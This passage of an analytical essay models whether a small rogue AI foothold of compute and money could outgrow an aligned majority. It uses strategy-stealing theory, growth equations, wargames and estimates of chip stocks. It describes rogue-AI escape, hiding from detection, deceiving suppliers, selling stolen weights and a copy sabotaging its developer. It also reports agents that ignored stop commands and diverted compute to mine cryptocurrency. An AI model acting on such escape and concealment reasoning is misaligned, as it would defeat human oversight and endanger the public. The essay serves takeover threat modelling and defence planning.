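# Can a small rogue AI foothold outgrow an aligned majority?

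## Why a majority might be enough, and why it might not

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most such systems would still run on their operators' machines, where people can retrain them or switch them off. A rogue foothold is the computing power, money and access that a misaligned system holds for itself when it acts outside its operators' control. AI agents have already defied or deceived their operators in minor incidents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that bulk-deleted a Meta AI safety director's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, and a Chinese agent that secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The mining case is closer to a foothold because mining turns computing power into money, which can buy more computing power.

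In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and asked how much of the long-run future the humans could expect to keep. The aligned majority, which holds the 99%, is made up of people, their institutions and the AI systems they direct. The foothold's share is its fraction of the world's resources, and containment means keeping that share below a dangerous level or reducing it to zero.

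Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Christiano's post, agreed that humans with 99% of resources, working alignment methods and no infighting would probably keep their 99%, but he was unsure how the world would reach that position. In the scenarios he usually worried about, misaligned systems were widely used and soon held most resources. A 1% foothold would arise in a world where alignment mostly works but a few misaligned systems slip through, by accident or because somebody built them maliciously. A copy that escaped onto a few rented servers would start with only a tiny fraction of 1%.

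Discussions of this contest usually measure each side's share in computing power. An AI system cannot run without chips, and more chips let it run more copies, work on problems for longer and train successors. Chips are also easier to count than influence, and they can be bought or stolen. But counting chips leaves out other resources that Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, considers important, such as control of strategic locations, reputations and technologies with long lead times.

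### The proportional argument

The case for the majority rests on game theory from *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. In the game, *n* players share a fixed amount of future power. Player *i* receives a share *sᵢ*, which depends on the action each player chooses and on an unknown fact *x* about the world. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and the other players' shares stay the same.

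Suppose the rogue controls one player in every hundred and follows some policy π, which may involve chance. The majority splits into 99 groups, each as large as the rogue, and every group draws its actions independently from π. The hundred groups are interchangeable, so each has the same expected share *r*. The shares add up to 1, so 100*r* = 1. The rogue's expected share is therefore 1/100, and the majority's is 99/100, whatever *x* turns out to be. Taylor's general theorem shows that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure a total expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* if it knows the other side's policy.

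The theorem is only about expected shares. It also holds for a lottery in which one player, drawn at random, takes everything. The majority's expected share is 99%, but the rogue still wins outright one time in a hundred. So the theorem shows that a small foothold has no built-in tendency to grow on average, but it doesn't show that the foothold will stay small.

In some games a majority can win much more than its proportional share. In Taylor's example, every player picks a number from 1 to *k*, and the players who picked the most popular number split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on one random number always wins, and each outsider has only a 1/*k* chance of guessing it, so with a large *k* the outsiders get almost nothing. This depends on secrecy, and Taylor thought that a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The 99-group strategy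 avoids this problem because each group has to keep its secrets among only as many members as the rogue has. But a majority can't count on getting more than the theorem guarantees. A reader commenting on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players cannot secure more than half the value.

The same reasoning applies to growth. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, imagines a hedge fund with a million dollars that mistakenly gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds and run the competitor's strategy in each. All ten funds then earn about the same return, and the original fund keeps about 90% of the money. If it can't copy a competitor that grows faster, its share may shrink. In the essay's other example, two firms start with $50 each. One triples its money every year while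 the other doubles it, and the faster-growing firm ends up with nearly all the wealth.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Whether real humans could do what the 99 groups do is a separate question. Christiano called the premise that they could the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that the humans can decide later how to use. Many strategies seem easy to copy in this way. For example, if a rogue AI can make money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the proceeds in its owner's account.

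The name "strategy-stealing" is misleading because nobody has to steal anything. It comes from a type of proof in game theory in which one player could, hypothetically, use the other's strategy. Christiano explained in the comments that the aligned AI need not observe the rogue at all, because it would use the same procedure the rogue used to find its plan. This partly answers Dai's worry that a rogue might follow plans too cryptic for humans to recognise. It also shows that the assumption is demanding, since it requires an aligned AI that plans for influence as well as a misaligned one does.

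Christiano presented the assumption as a plausible default for which there is no clean argument, and listed eleven ways it could fail. He considered a failure of alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI but cannot give it the goals they want, building it is a strategy open only to those who like whatever goals it ends up with. A milder version of this problem could affect growth. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the eleven failures into groups, observed that people can more easily train AI systems, build institutions and coordinate around goals when it is easy to check whether they have been achieved. A rogue with a simple goal might therefore grow a little faster each year than a majority with complicated ones.

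Humans are fragile in ways that software is not, and a rogue AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable, so that humans would have to spend enormous sums on sealed environments to survive. Christiano noted that machines may be vulnerable too, since they rely on complex infrastructure that can fail or come under attack. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, an attacker can also redirect it by changing the user's mind.

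Threats also break the theorem, because they can shrink the total that the players divide. As an invented example, suppose the rogue has 1 point, the majority has 99, and the rogue can take an action with a 10% chance of destroying everything on both sides. The rogue's expected loss would be 0.1 points, and the majority's would be 9.9. A majority that cared only about its expected holdings would give up almost 10 points to prevent the attempt. Copying the threat wouldn't remove this asymmetry, because the majority would be risking 99 points to gain at most 1. Real bargaining might go differently, because a majority known to give in would invite more threats and so has reason to refuse.

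### Objections from users, attackers and secrecy

Dai argued that being aligned in the usual sense puts an AI at a disadvantage against a rogue AI. Researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that they accept correction and defer to the people they serve. People make strategic mistakes, overlook valuable resources, and cannot follow a superhuman plan. Unlike a rogue AI, an AI that respects their judgement is constrained by these limits.

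Christiano replied that deference need not be so narrow. The instruction to the AI would be closer to "acquire influence that I can use later, and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company". If the user came to expect that rival AIs were gathering more useful resources, the user would want the AI to do the same, and a good AI would do it. Dai answered with a chess analogy. A human playing against a superhuman program may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but knowing this doesn't help unless the human hands every move to another program that simply plays to win.

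The chess example seems right, though limited, and it shows a drawback of Christiano's solution. Humans can probably match a rogue's planning by delegating more, but they would then rely more heavily on alignment methods that might be faulty. If they insist on approving each step, they will act more slowly. How much this matters depends on the majority's goal. Even a small handicap compounds in a race to accumulate resources, but a side with 99 times the resources can tolerate a good deal of inefficiency when it is hunting for one small foothold.

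Another objection is that attack may be easier than defence, because a defender must secure every weak point while an attacker needs only one. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* presents a version of this argument as the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in any one domain that suffices for takeover, such as engineered pathogens, then defending every other domain won't prevent the takeover. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, since the conclusion depends on whether such a domain exists. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, but it describes its ratings as speculative and leaves the overall balance uncertain.

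The same post explains why people may not let defensive AI use its full strength. An aligned AI answers to people or organisations that must obey the law. A private security company's AI would have few legal options outside its clients' servers. An AI police force could act only after a crime and only on its own state's territory, and an AI army that crossed borders might start a war. Looser rules could endanger the public, and a powerful system that broke the law would probably provoke a backlash. Unlike these systems, a rogue AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and hire people under false pretences.

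Defenders also have advantages. The post acknowledges that they can draw openly on money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities. Their legal position is stronger against an escaped system than against an AI whose owner wants it to take power, because the escaped system's owner will usually agree to its removal, though the owners of the machines it has broken into may be harder to find and persuade. Defenders can use AI as well. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance pt 1* makes the case for giving security professionals the best available tools, so that they patch weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and for making vaccines so readily available that a manufactured pandemic has little chance. These measures work best when they are in place beforehand.

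Recorded opinion on the assumption as a whole leans sceptical. Twenty-three readers of Christiano's post estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has argued that attack is easier than defence and that people would not trust defensive AI enough to let it act, put it at 20%. The readers chose to answer, so their answers are weak evidence of wider opinion.

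Secrecy is a harder problem than any of these handicaps. A rogue with 1% of resources might stay hidden and plan a single attack that kills or disables the majority. The majority's analogous strategy is to destroy the rogue with overwhelming force, but it can't attack an opponent it doesn't know about. The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, and a majority could search for footholds before any of them struck. But the majority would have to search for the rogue, while the rogue already knows where the majority is, so Taylor's symmetry no longer holds.

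The objection still holds only if the foothold can stay hidden for long enough and such a small actor can strike a blow of that size. Some rogues would also strike too early, and their failed attempts would warn everyone else. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to gamble on a poor chance instead of waiting for a good one.

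### A shutdown exercise in Washington

In about 2025 a group of AI researchers and current and former government officials met in Washington to play through a crisis based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems that help to build their successors become superhuman by the end of 2027. During the game an AI conspicuously went rogue. The players responded with an international shutdown, unplugging the servers over a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because the hidden system would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand by hacking, manipulating people or some means they had not thought of. A participant who later described the game added that the shutdown had also removed every AI that might have competed with the hidden one.

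The proportional argument assumes that the majority's 99% is switched on, but the players had turned most of theirs off. Their defeat therefore illustrates how turning AIs off, the most natural response to a rogue AI, can remove the advantage that Taylor's theorem and Christiano's assumption both depend on. It isn't a counterexample to either. The players also decided by discussion that they had lost, without playing out the years in which the foothold would have had to find money and chips while people searched for it.

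The exercise's design limits what we can infer from it. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in another session. A dozen people took roles such as US President and White House chief of staff, and each 30-minute round represented a few months. Dice decided the AI's values, and the pace of AI progress came from the forecast. Adler remarked that a real superintelligence would have planned better than he did, so a human player may understate the danger. On the other hand, the rules give the AI its superhuman abilities in advance, and the people in the room decide whether a clever move succeeds. Results also depend on the set-up. A player in two other sessions reported that the humans won easily when an alarmed and competent US government led an international pause, and that the AIs won easily when China had that role.

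Such games can show how people make decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 games over four years and found that races between developers repeatedly destabilised the situation and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. At the research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran one scenario four times, asking a simulated National Security Council committee to advise the President on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Repeating such games can expose confusion over who has authority to act, or a habit of acting late, but it cannot measure how fast an escaped AI would acquire chips or how many of its copies investigators would find.

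### The quantities in dispute

Much of the disagreement over the 1% foothold comes down to these questions about rates and delays. Dai's handicap and Finnveden's simple goals matter because they affect the difference between the foothold's growth rate and the majority's. The foothold's share rises when it grows faster than the majority and falls when it grows more slowly.

The arguments about law and trust concern the mobilised fraction, the share of the majority's resources that people actually use to find and remove the foothold. Suppose defenders have 99 times the rogue's resources but get only a tenth as much out of each unit. Their effort is 9.9 times the rogue's if they commit everything, but only about a tenth of the rogue's if they commit 1%.

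The hidden first strike depends on the detection lag, the time from the start of a foothold until defenders know of it. Detection alone is not enough. The Washington players saw the danger at once but lost months in the response lag, the time between detection and removal at full strength.

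## How a difference in growth rates changes shares

If both sides grow at constant rates, the foothold's starting share and the difference in growth rates determine when it catches up with the majority. Of the two firms that started with equal money, one triples it every year and the other doubles it, so the ratio between them rises by half each year, whatever the amounts. A faster-growing foothold gains on the majority in the same way but starts much further behind.

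### The share equation

Let *R* be the foothold's computing power and *M* the majority's. With exponential growth,

*R* = *R*₀ exp(*rt*) and *M* = *M*₀ exp(*gt*),

where *r* and *g* are continuous growth rates. Anything that doubles every *D* years has a rate of ln 2/*D*, or about 0.69/*D*. The foothold's share *s* is *R*/(*R* + *M*), so dividing *R* by *M* gives the odds of the share:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = (*R*₀/*M*₀) exp((*r* − *g*)*t*).

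The logarithm of the odds therefore moves in a straight line, changing by *r* − *g* every year. Differentiating gives the share equation:

*ds/dt* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*r* − *g*).

While the share *s* is very small, *s*(1 − *s*) is too, so the share barely changes in percentage points even when its log-odds are rising fast.

Parity comes when the odds reach 1, which takes

*T* = ln((1 − *s*₀)/*s*₀)/(*r* − *g*) years,

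where *s*₀ is the starting share. Because *s*₀ sits inside a logarithm, making a small foothold ten times smaller adds a fixed delay of about 2.3/(*r* − *g*) years. The delay is the same whether the share drops from 1 in a thousand to 1 in ten thousand or from 1 in a million to 1 in ten million. The differential divides the whole expression, so halving it doubles the entire wait.

### Six years, nineteen months or never

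Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose the majority's computing power grows at the same rate, doubling every nine months, so that *g* is 0.92 a year, and the foothold starts with 1 part in 100,000.

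A foothold that doubles every three months has a growth rate of 2.77, which makes the differential 1.85. The natural logarithm of 99,999 is 11.5, so the foothold reaches parity after 11.5/1.85, or about 6.2 years. If it doubles every month, it reaches parity in about 1.6 years. If it doubles once a year, it never reaches parity. After ten years it would be about a thousand times its original size but would hold only about 1 part in a million of the total.

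A foothold stays small for most of the time it takes to reach a 50% share. The one that doubles every three months takes 3.7 years to reach 1%, then another 2.5 years to reach 50%. A foothold could become dangerous well before that, and the same straight line gives the time to reach any other share.

These doubling times are fast by commercial standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute roughly quadrupled each year, doubling every six months, and it could raise billions of dollars and sign contracts openly. A foothold that started at 1 part in 100,000 and matched OpenAI's pace would need about 25 years to reach parity.

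### The size and growth of the world's stock

The nine-month figure describes newly sold capacity, but the share equation uses the growth rate of the total stock. The two growth rates match once sales have grown at a steady rate for long enough. If additions grow as *a*₀ exp(*gt*), the accumulated stock is *a*₀ exp(*gt*)/*g* plus a constant left over from earlier years, which becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. If a fixed fraction of chips fails each year, the stock is smaller but ends up growing at the same rate.

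At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than two years old make up only about 16% of everything sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever, and that retirements probably have little effect.

After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while, and then its growth rate falls towards that of sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and later estimates of the stock fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock then tripled in 2025, and Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) measured 2.6-fold growth over a year. So nine months is now a fair doubling time for the stock as well. If sales levelled off, the stock would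 keep rising by the same amount each quarter, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

To express a foothold as a share, we also need the total stock of AI computing power. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips take time to install. If the total sold grows 2.6 times in 2026, it would reach about 50 million by the end of the year, a projection that is accurate enough for our purposes here.

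A foothold of 100 H100s is 1 part in 500,000 of a total of 50 million, and a foothold of 10,000 is 1 part in 5,000, or 0.02%. Even the larger foothold would be under 1% of the biggest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. The table shows the time to parity for different starting sizes, assuming the majority doubles every nine months.

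| Foothold doubles every | 100 chips | 500 chips (1 in 100,000) | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 months | 7.1 years | 6.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 months | 28 years | 25 years | 18 years |
| 9 months | share constant | share constant | share constant |
| year | share falls | share falls | share falls |

If a foothold doubles every three months, starting with 10,000 chips instead of 100 saves it two and a half years. An error in the projected stock matters even less. If the stock were actually 20 million, the same foothold would arrive six months sooner.

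Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the same year, much faster than its raw computing power in operations per second, because some newer chips are much better suited to running agents. A foothold that rents the newest chips also benefits, so the improvement doesn't change its share, but one confined to old or neglected machines falls further behind than a count of operations would suggest.

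### Additions, removals and the majority's own growth

The foothold's growth rate is *r* = *a* − *d*, where *a* is the yearly rate at which each unit of computing power it holds brings in new units, and *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders remove what it holds. The log-odds therefore change by *a* − *d* − *g* each year. Defenders can slow the foothold's additions, speed up removals or make the majority grow faster, and an equal change in any of these rates has the same effect on the share.

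A foothold that would double every three months if nobody interfered has an *a* of 2.77. Its share stops rising once *d* reaches 1.85, which means it keeps each machine for six and a half months on average. To make the foothold shrink in absolute terms, defenders have to cut that time to a little over four months, so that its reproduction number, *a*/*d*, falls below one. For a foothold that would double monthly, the corresponding times are about 49 and 44 days.

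Between these two thresholds, the foothold gains computing power but loses share. If the danger depends on its share, defenders are winning. But if some fixed amount of computing power is enough to do serious harm, for example by designing a pathogen, the foothold still becomes dangerous, only later.

Faster growth by the majority is the hardest of these measures to carry out. To hold back the foothold that doubles every three months by growth alone, the majority would have to expand sixteenfold every year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories have absorbed the spare capacity, even fourfold annual growth would require that spending to more than double every year. Slowing the foothold's additions looks more practical. If defenders halved *a*, the foothold would double every six months and reach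 parity in 25 years instead of 6.

Defenders can only remove what they have found, so *d* is close to zero during the detection lag. Measures that make computing power harder to obtain, such as identity checks on people who rent chips, also slow undiscovered footholds.

### Why early growth bends

A foothold can keep doubling only while there are enough machines to break into, money to steal or chips to rent. The standard model of such a limit is logistic growth,

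*dR/dt* = *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *K* is the largest size the foothold can reach. When *R* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. At half of *K* the growth rate has fallen by half, and near *K* it is almost zero. The share equation traces a similar S-shaped curve, but only because no share can exceed 100%. *K* may be a small fraction of what the majority holds, and in that case parity never comes.

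Suppose a foothold starts with 500 chips and initially doubles every three months, but only 50,000 chips in the world are badly enough protected for it to take. After one year it has about 7,000 chips, compared with 8,000 if its growth were unlimited. Investigators estimating the size of a hidden network could easily miss that difference. After three years it has about 49,000 chips, compared with about 2 million if its growth were unlimited.

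Chip production limits even a foothold with unlimited money. To keep growing at rate *r*, a foothold with share *s* must add *rs* times the world's stock each year, while manufacturers add about *g* times the stock, so it needs their entire output once its share reaches *g*/*r*. That share is one third for a foothold doubling every three months and one ninth for one doubling every month. Beyond that point it has to take chips that the majority already holds, so neither foothold can reach parity at its original pace by buying alone.

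Legitimate companies face the same constraint. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two laboratories with 20% of the world's AI computing power quadruple their holdings each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can grow little faster than chip production. The illustration fixes the growth of the world total, so the laboratories' faster growth leaves less for everyone else. If everyone else's holdings tripled each year instead, as in the share equation, the laboratories would have only about half the total after five years. For a foothold that starts at 1 part in 100,000, the two assumptions give almost the same result until its share becomes large.

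### Extrapolating from the first doublings

A forecast of overtaking usually takes a doubling time from the foothold's early growth and assumes that it lasts until parity. That assumption is the weakest step in the argument. In the six-year example, the foothold has to double 25 times, growing from 500 chips to about 16 billion H100-equivalents, and an observer might have seen only three or four of those doublings. If the long-run doubling time were four months instead of three, parity would take ten years. If it were nine months, the foothold would never reach parity. If the starting share were a tenth of the estimate, the foothold would reach parity only 15 months later than forecast.

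Several examples from the AI industry show that growth over a short period can be a poor guide to later growth. Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023. Projecting that rate over the next two years would have given a 36-fold increase, about six times the actual increase. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom makes for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. That rate would mean sixteenfold growth a year, but part of the jump came from a switch to more powerful chips, and the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it had kept tripling every quarter, it would have exceeded world economic output within two years.

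The majority's growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI found some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the majority's doubling time lengthened to 18 months, the foothold that doubles once a year would start gaining share. Starting at 1 part in 100,000, it would still need 50 years to match the majority.

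When the growth rates vary, the change in the log-odds over any period equals the average difference between them multiplied by the length of the period. A foothold that doubles every three months for two years, and then grows only as fast as the majority, multiplies its share by about 40. If it starts at 1 part in 100,000, its share rises to 0.04% and stays there.

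## Whether size speeds growth or slows it

The doubling times used so far stay the same however large each side becomes. In practice, an actor's size may affect how fast it grows. A large company can afford equipment that a small one can't, but it may also have used up its best opportunities. A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

*dx/dt* = *a* · *x*^θ.

Suppose an actor's resources *x* increase by *a* · *x*^θ per unit of time, where *a* is how productively the actor uses them and the exponent θ (theta) sets the returns to size. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate, *a* · *x*^(θ − 1). If two actors have the same *a*, they grow at the same rate when θ is 1, so their relative size never changes. The larger actor grows faster and pulls away when θ is above 1, and the smaller one grows faster and catches up in relative size when θ is below 1.

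If the majority starts with 99 units and the foothold with 1, and both have the same *a*, the majority's initial growth rate is 99^(θ − 1) times the foothold's. At θ = 1.2 the majority grows about 2.5 times as fast as the foothold, and at θ = 0.8 the foothold grows about 2.5 times as fast as the majority. The table assumes that the majority starts out doubling every nine months.

| θ | Foothold's first doubling time, at its starting rate | Foothold's share after three years |
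|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 8% |
| 1 | 9 months | 1% |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 0.06% |

At θ = 0.8, the foothold would hold 23% after ten years. Diminishing returns alone would keep moving its share toward half but never past it, because the foothold's advantage disappears as it grows.

At θ = 1.2, the formula makes the majority infinitely large after 5.4 years, by which time the foothold has grown only 13-fold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such a curve requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink toward zero. But training a model takes months and building a chip factory takes years, so the formula can describe only part of the growth. A single exponent probably doesn't hold across very different sizes either. For example, at θ = 0.8 a foothold with 1 part in 100,000 would double every 27 days.

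If the same law of increasing returns applies to both sides, the larger side grows faster and gains share. People often cite increasing returns as a reason to fear runaway AI, since a system that improves itself could use each gain to improve faster, but the majority could do the same. To hold its share at θ = 1.2, a 1% foothold needs an *a* 2.5 times the majority's, and a foothold with 1 part in 100,000 needs an *a* ten times the majority's. If a foothold's advantage is larger than that, its share rises, and the advantage it needs shrinks as it grows.

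The majority can also choose how to organise itself. If large organisations grow slowly because they are unwieldy, the majority can split into 99 parts, like the hedge fund in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, and each part will grow as fast as the foothold. If size helps, the parts can pool their resources instead. When everyone is competing for the same scarce chips or customers, neither the foothold nor the majority's parts gain from being small. The foothold benefits from diminishing returns mainly when it can exploit opportunities that are closed to the majority.

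### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson explored increasing returns between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. He supposes that advanced AI lets countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so that growth keeps speeding up. Each country follows a hyperbolic curve,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

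where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. This is the case θ = 2, in which the growth rate is proportional to size. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so at first it would grow eight times as fast. Eventually the largest economy would produce nearly everything.

Trade changes this result, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. By this reasoning, a 1% foothold could not outgrow the majority on its own unless the majority broke up into a hundred or more isolated pieces.

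Davidson was more persuaded by the objection that countries behind the leader can copy technology the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. He concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Trade and copying would also help a hidden rogue. If it can rent chips through a front company and download published software, it shares the benefits of the majority's size. So increasing returns protect the majority only to the extent that the majority can keep the rogue out of its markets and away from its technology.

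In Forethought's essay, Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world, a case closer in scale to the foothold. He generously supposed that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. It would overtake them after nine doublings, so if it had nine months before rivals caught up with its AI, its capital would have to double every month. He thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of rapid improvement in AI software came first.

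The company's chance depends on a temporary monopoly on the best AI. An escaped model wouldn't have one, because its developer would normally still have the original.

### Advantages a small rogue might have

A foothold with a few hundred chips can live off the easiest targets, such as careless server owners and gullible fraud victims, while one a thousand times larger would have to attack better-protected targets too. Law-abiding actors don't exploit the easy targets, so the rogue competes for them mostly with other criminals. As in the logistic model, growth slows as these targets run out, so returns to size diminish.

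A rogue also pays no dividends, and if it evades tax it can reinvest everything left after running costs. This raises *a* without changing θ. It is less of an advantage over AI companies than over ordinary firms, because outside investment pays for most of the leading AI laboratories' spending (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). A rogue that reinvests all its income may still grow more slowly than a laboratory that can raise billions on top of its revenue.

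A rogue AI's most valuable asset may be its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again.

### What stolen weights are worth

Xu and Shulman (2021) argued in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that counting only an escaped model's money and chips greatly understates its wealth. They imagined a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training a model, Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so Alice seems to have little chance of overtaking it.

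They compared Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has only 0.01% of the fund's money, but also knows its trading strategies, which might be worth closer to 10% of the fund. Alice likewise has the technology that much of Alpha's future revenue depends on, and could sell it to a competitor, Beta.

Xu and Shulman valued the weights at between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. They assumed that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. But those assumptions give a maximum of $750 billion. If models like Alice came to produce much of the world's output, the weights could be worth a sizeable part of the world's wealth.

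In a comment on the post, Ben Pace argued that two sellers can cut profits by far more than half, since each can undercut the other until prices reach the cost of production. Xu replied that perfect competition would in theory push prices down to the cost of supplying one more unit, which is very low for software, but he didn't know how far this happens in practice.

Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo thought the post underestimated Alice. Hobson objected to treating resources as a fixed quantity that each side owns, because an attacker can steal them or turn them against their owners. Kokotajlo pointed out that the copy of Alice still at Alpha might refuse to cooperate or sabotage the company's plans. If he is right, some of the computing power that seems to belong to the aligned majority doesn't serve it.

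Pace's objection looks stronger now that capable models are available for free. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

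Someone who bought a stolen copy of a released model would be paying for a lead of a few months. The buyer would also be breaking the law and would have to trust a model that is selling copies of itself. An unreleased model with a longer lead would be worth more, but its value would fall as others caught up.

Even a very profitable sale would mainly increase the foothold's starting size. If the foothold doubles every three months, a sale that raised its share from 1 part in 100,000 to 1% would let it reach parity 3.7 years sooner but wouldn't raise its growth rate.

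### A start-up with extra burdens

An escaped model keeps the abilities it had when it left, while legitimate developers go on releasing better models. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, describes such a system as an AI start-up that also has to hide its ownership and final goals. The system has to stay hidden, improve itself and gather resources, and these tasks conflict. A large training run makes the system easier to notice, but if it doesn't improve, it loses its advantage over other AI systems.

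A reader replied that secret training runs aren't difficult, since outsiders know nothing about the runs at several small laboratories. Another comment noted that the companies supplying those laboratories' data centres presumably know who their customers are. A rogue AI would therefore have to deceive its suppliers as well as the public.

Some of the resources needed for hiding barely depend on a foothold's size. A foothold needs false identities, ways to pay and spare copies in case defenders find the first ones, whether it runs on 100 chips or 10,000. If all this uses the equivalent of 20 chips, the smaller foothold loses a fifth of its computing power and the larger one loses 0.2%. Very small footholds therefore face increasing returns to size, and there may be a critical size below which they shrink.

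We can roughly estimate how much a foothold would lose if its software fell behind. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of given ability to a third each year. "Effective compute" is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The majority's stock of chips grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and its software improves at 1.10, so its effective compute grows at 2.02. A foothold whose software never improved would have to double its chips every four months just to keep its share. If it doubled them every three months, it would need 15 years to match the majority's effective compute, instead of the 6 it would need if its software kept pace. These figures assume that software for running models improves as fast as software for training them.

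Copying would remove most of this handicap. A foothold that stayed four months behind by downloading open models would need about 1.4 times as much computing power as the majority for the same result. That would delay parity by less than three months. However, the foothold would have to rely on models that don't share its goals, or retrain them until they did, so it would face an alignment problem of its own. Published algorithms may also help small developers less than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones.

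Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as training gets cheaper, more people can train a model of a given ability, while those who could already afford to train one get a better model for the same money. So a foothold can become more capable every year and still be behind.

How much that matters depends on the task. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer with a constant training budget of $1,000 to one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. In the paper's model, the gap in how accurately the two developers' AIs predict text peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because additional computing power brings diminishing improvements.

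Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, the gap persists. An outdated rogue could therefore keep earning money from fraudulent emails, which only have to fool their readers. But it would do progressively worse at hiding from the newest defensive AI, because the standard for hiding keeps rising.

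### Estimates from AI research and hacking

The usual model of research growth is

*dA/dt* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β),

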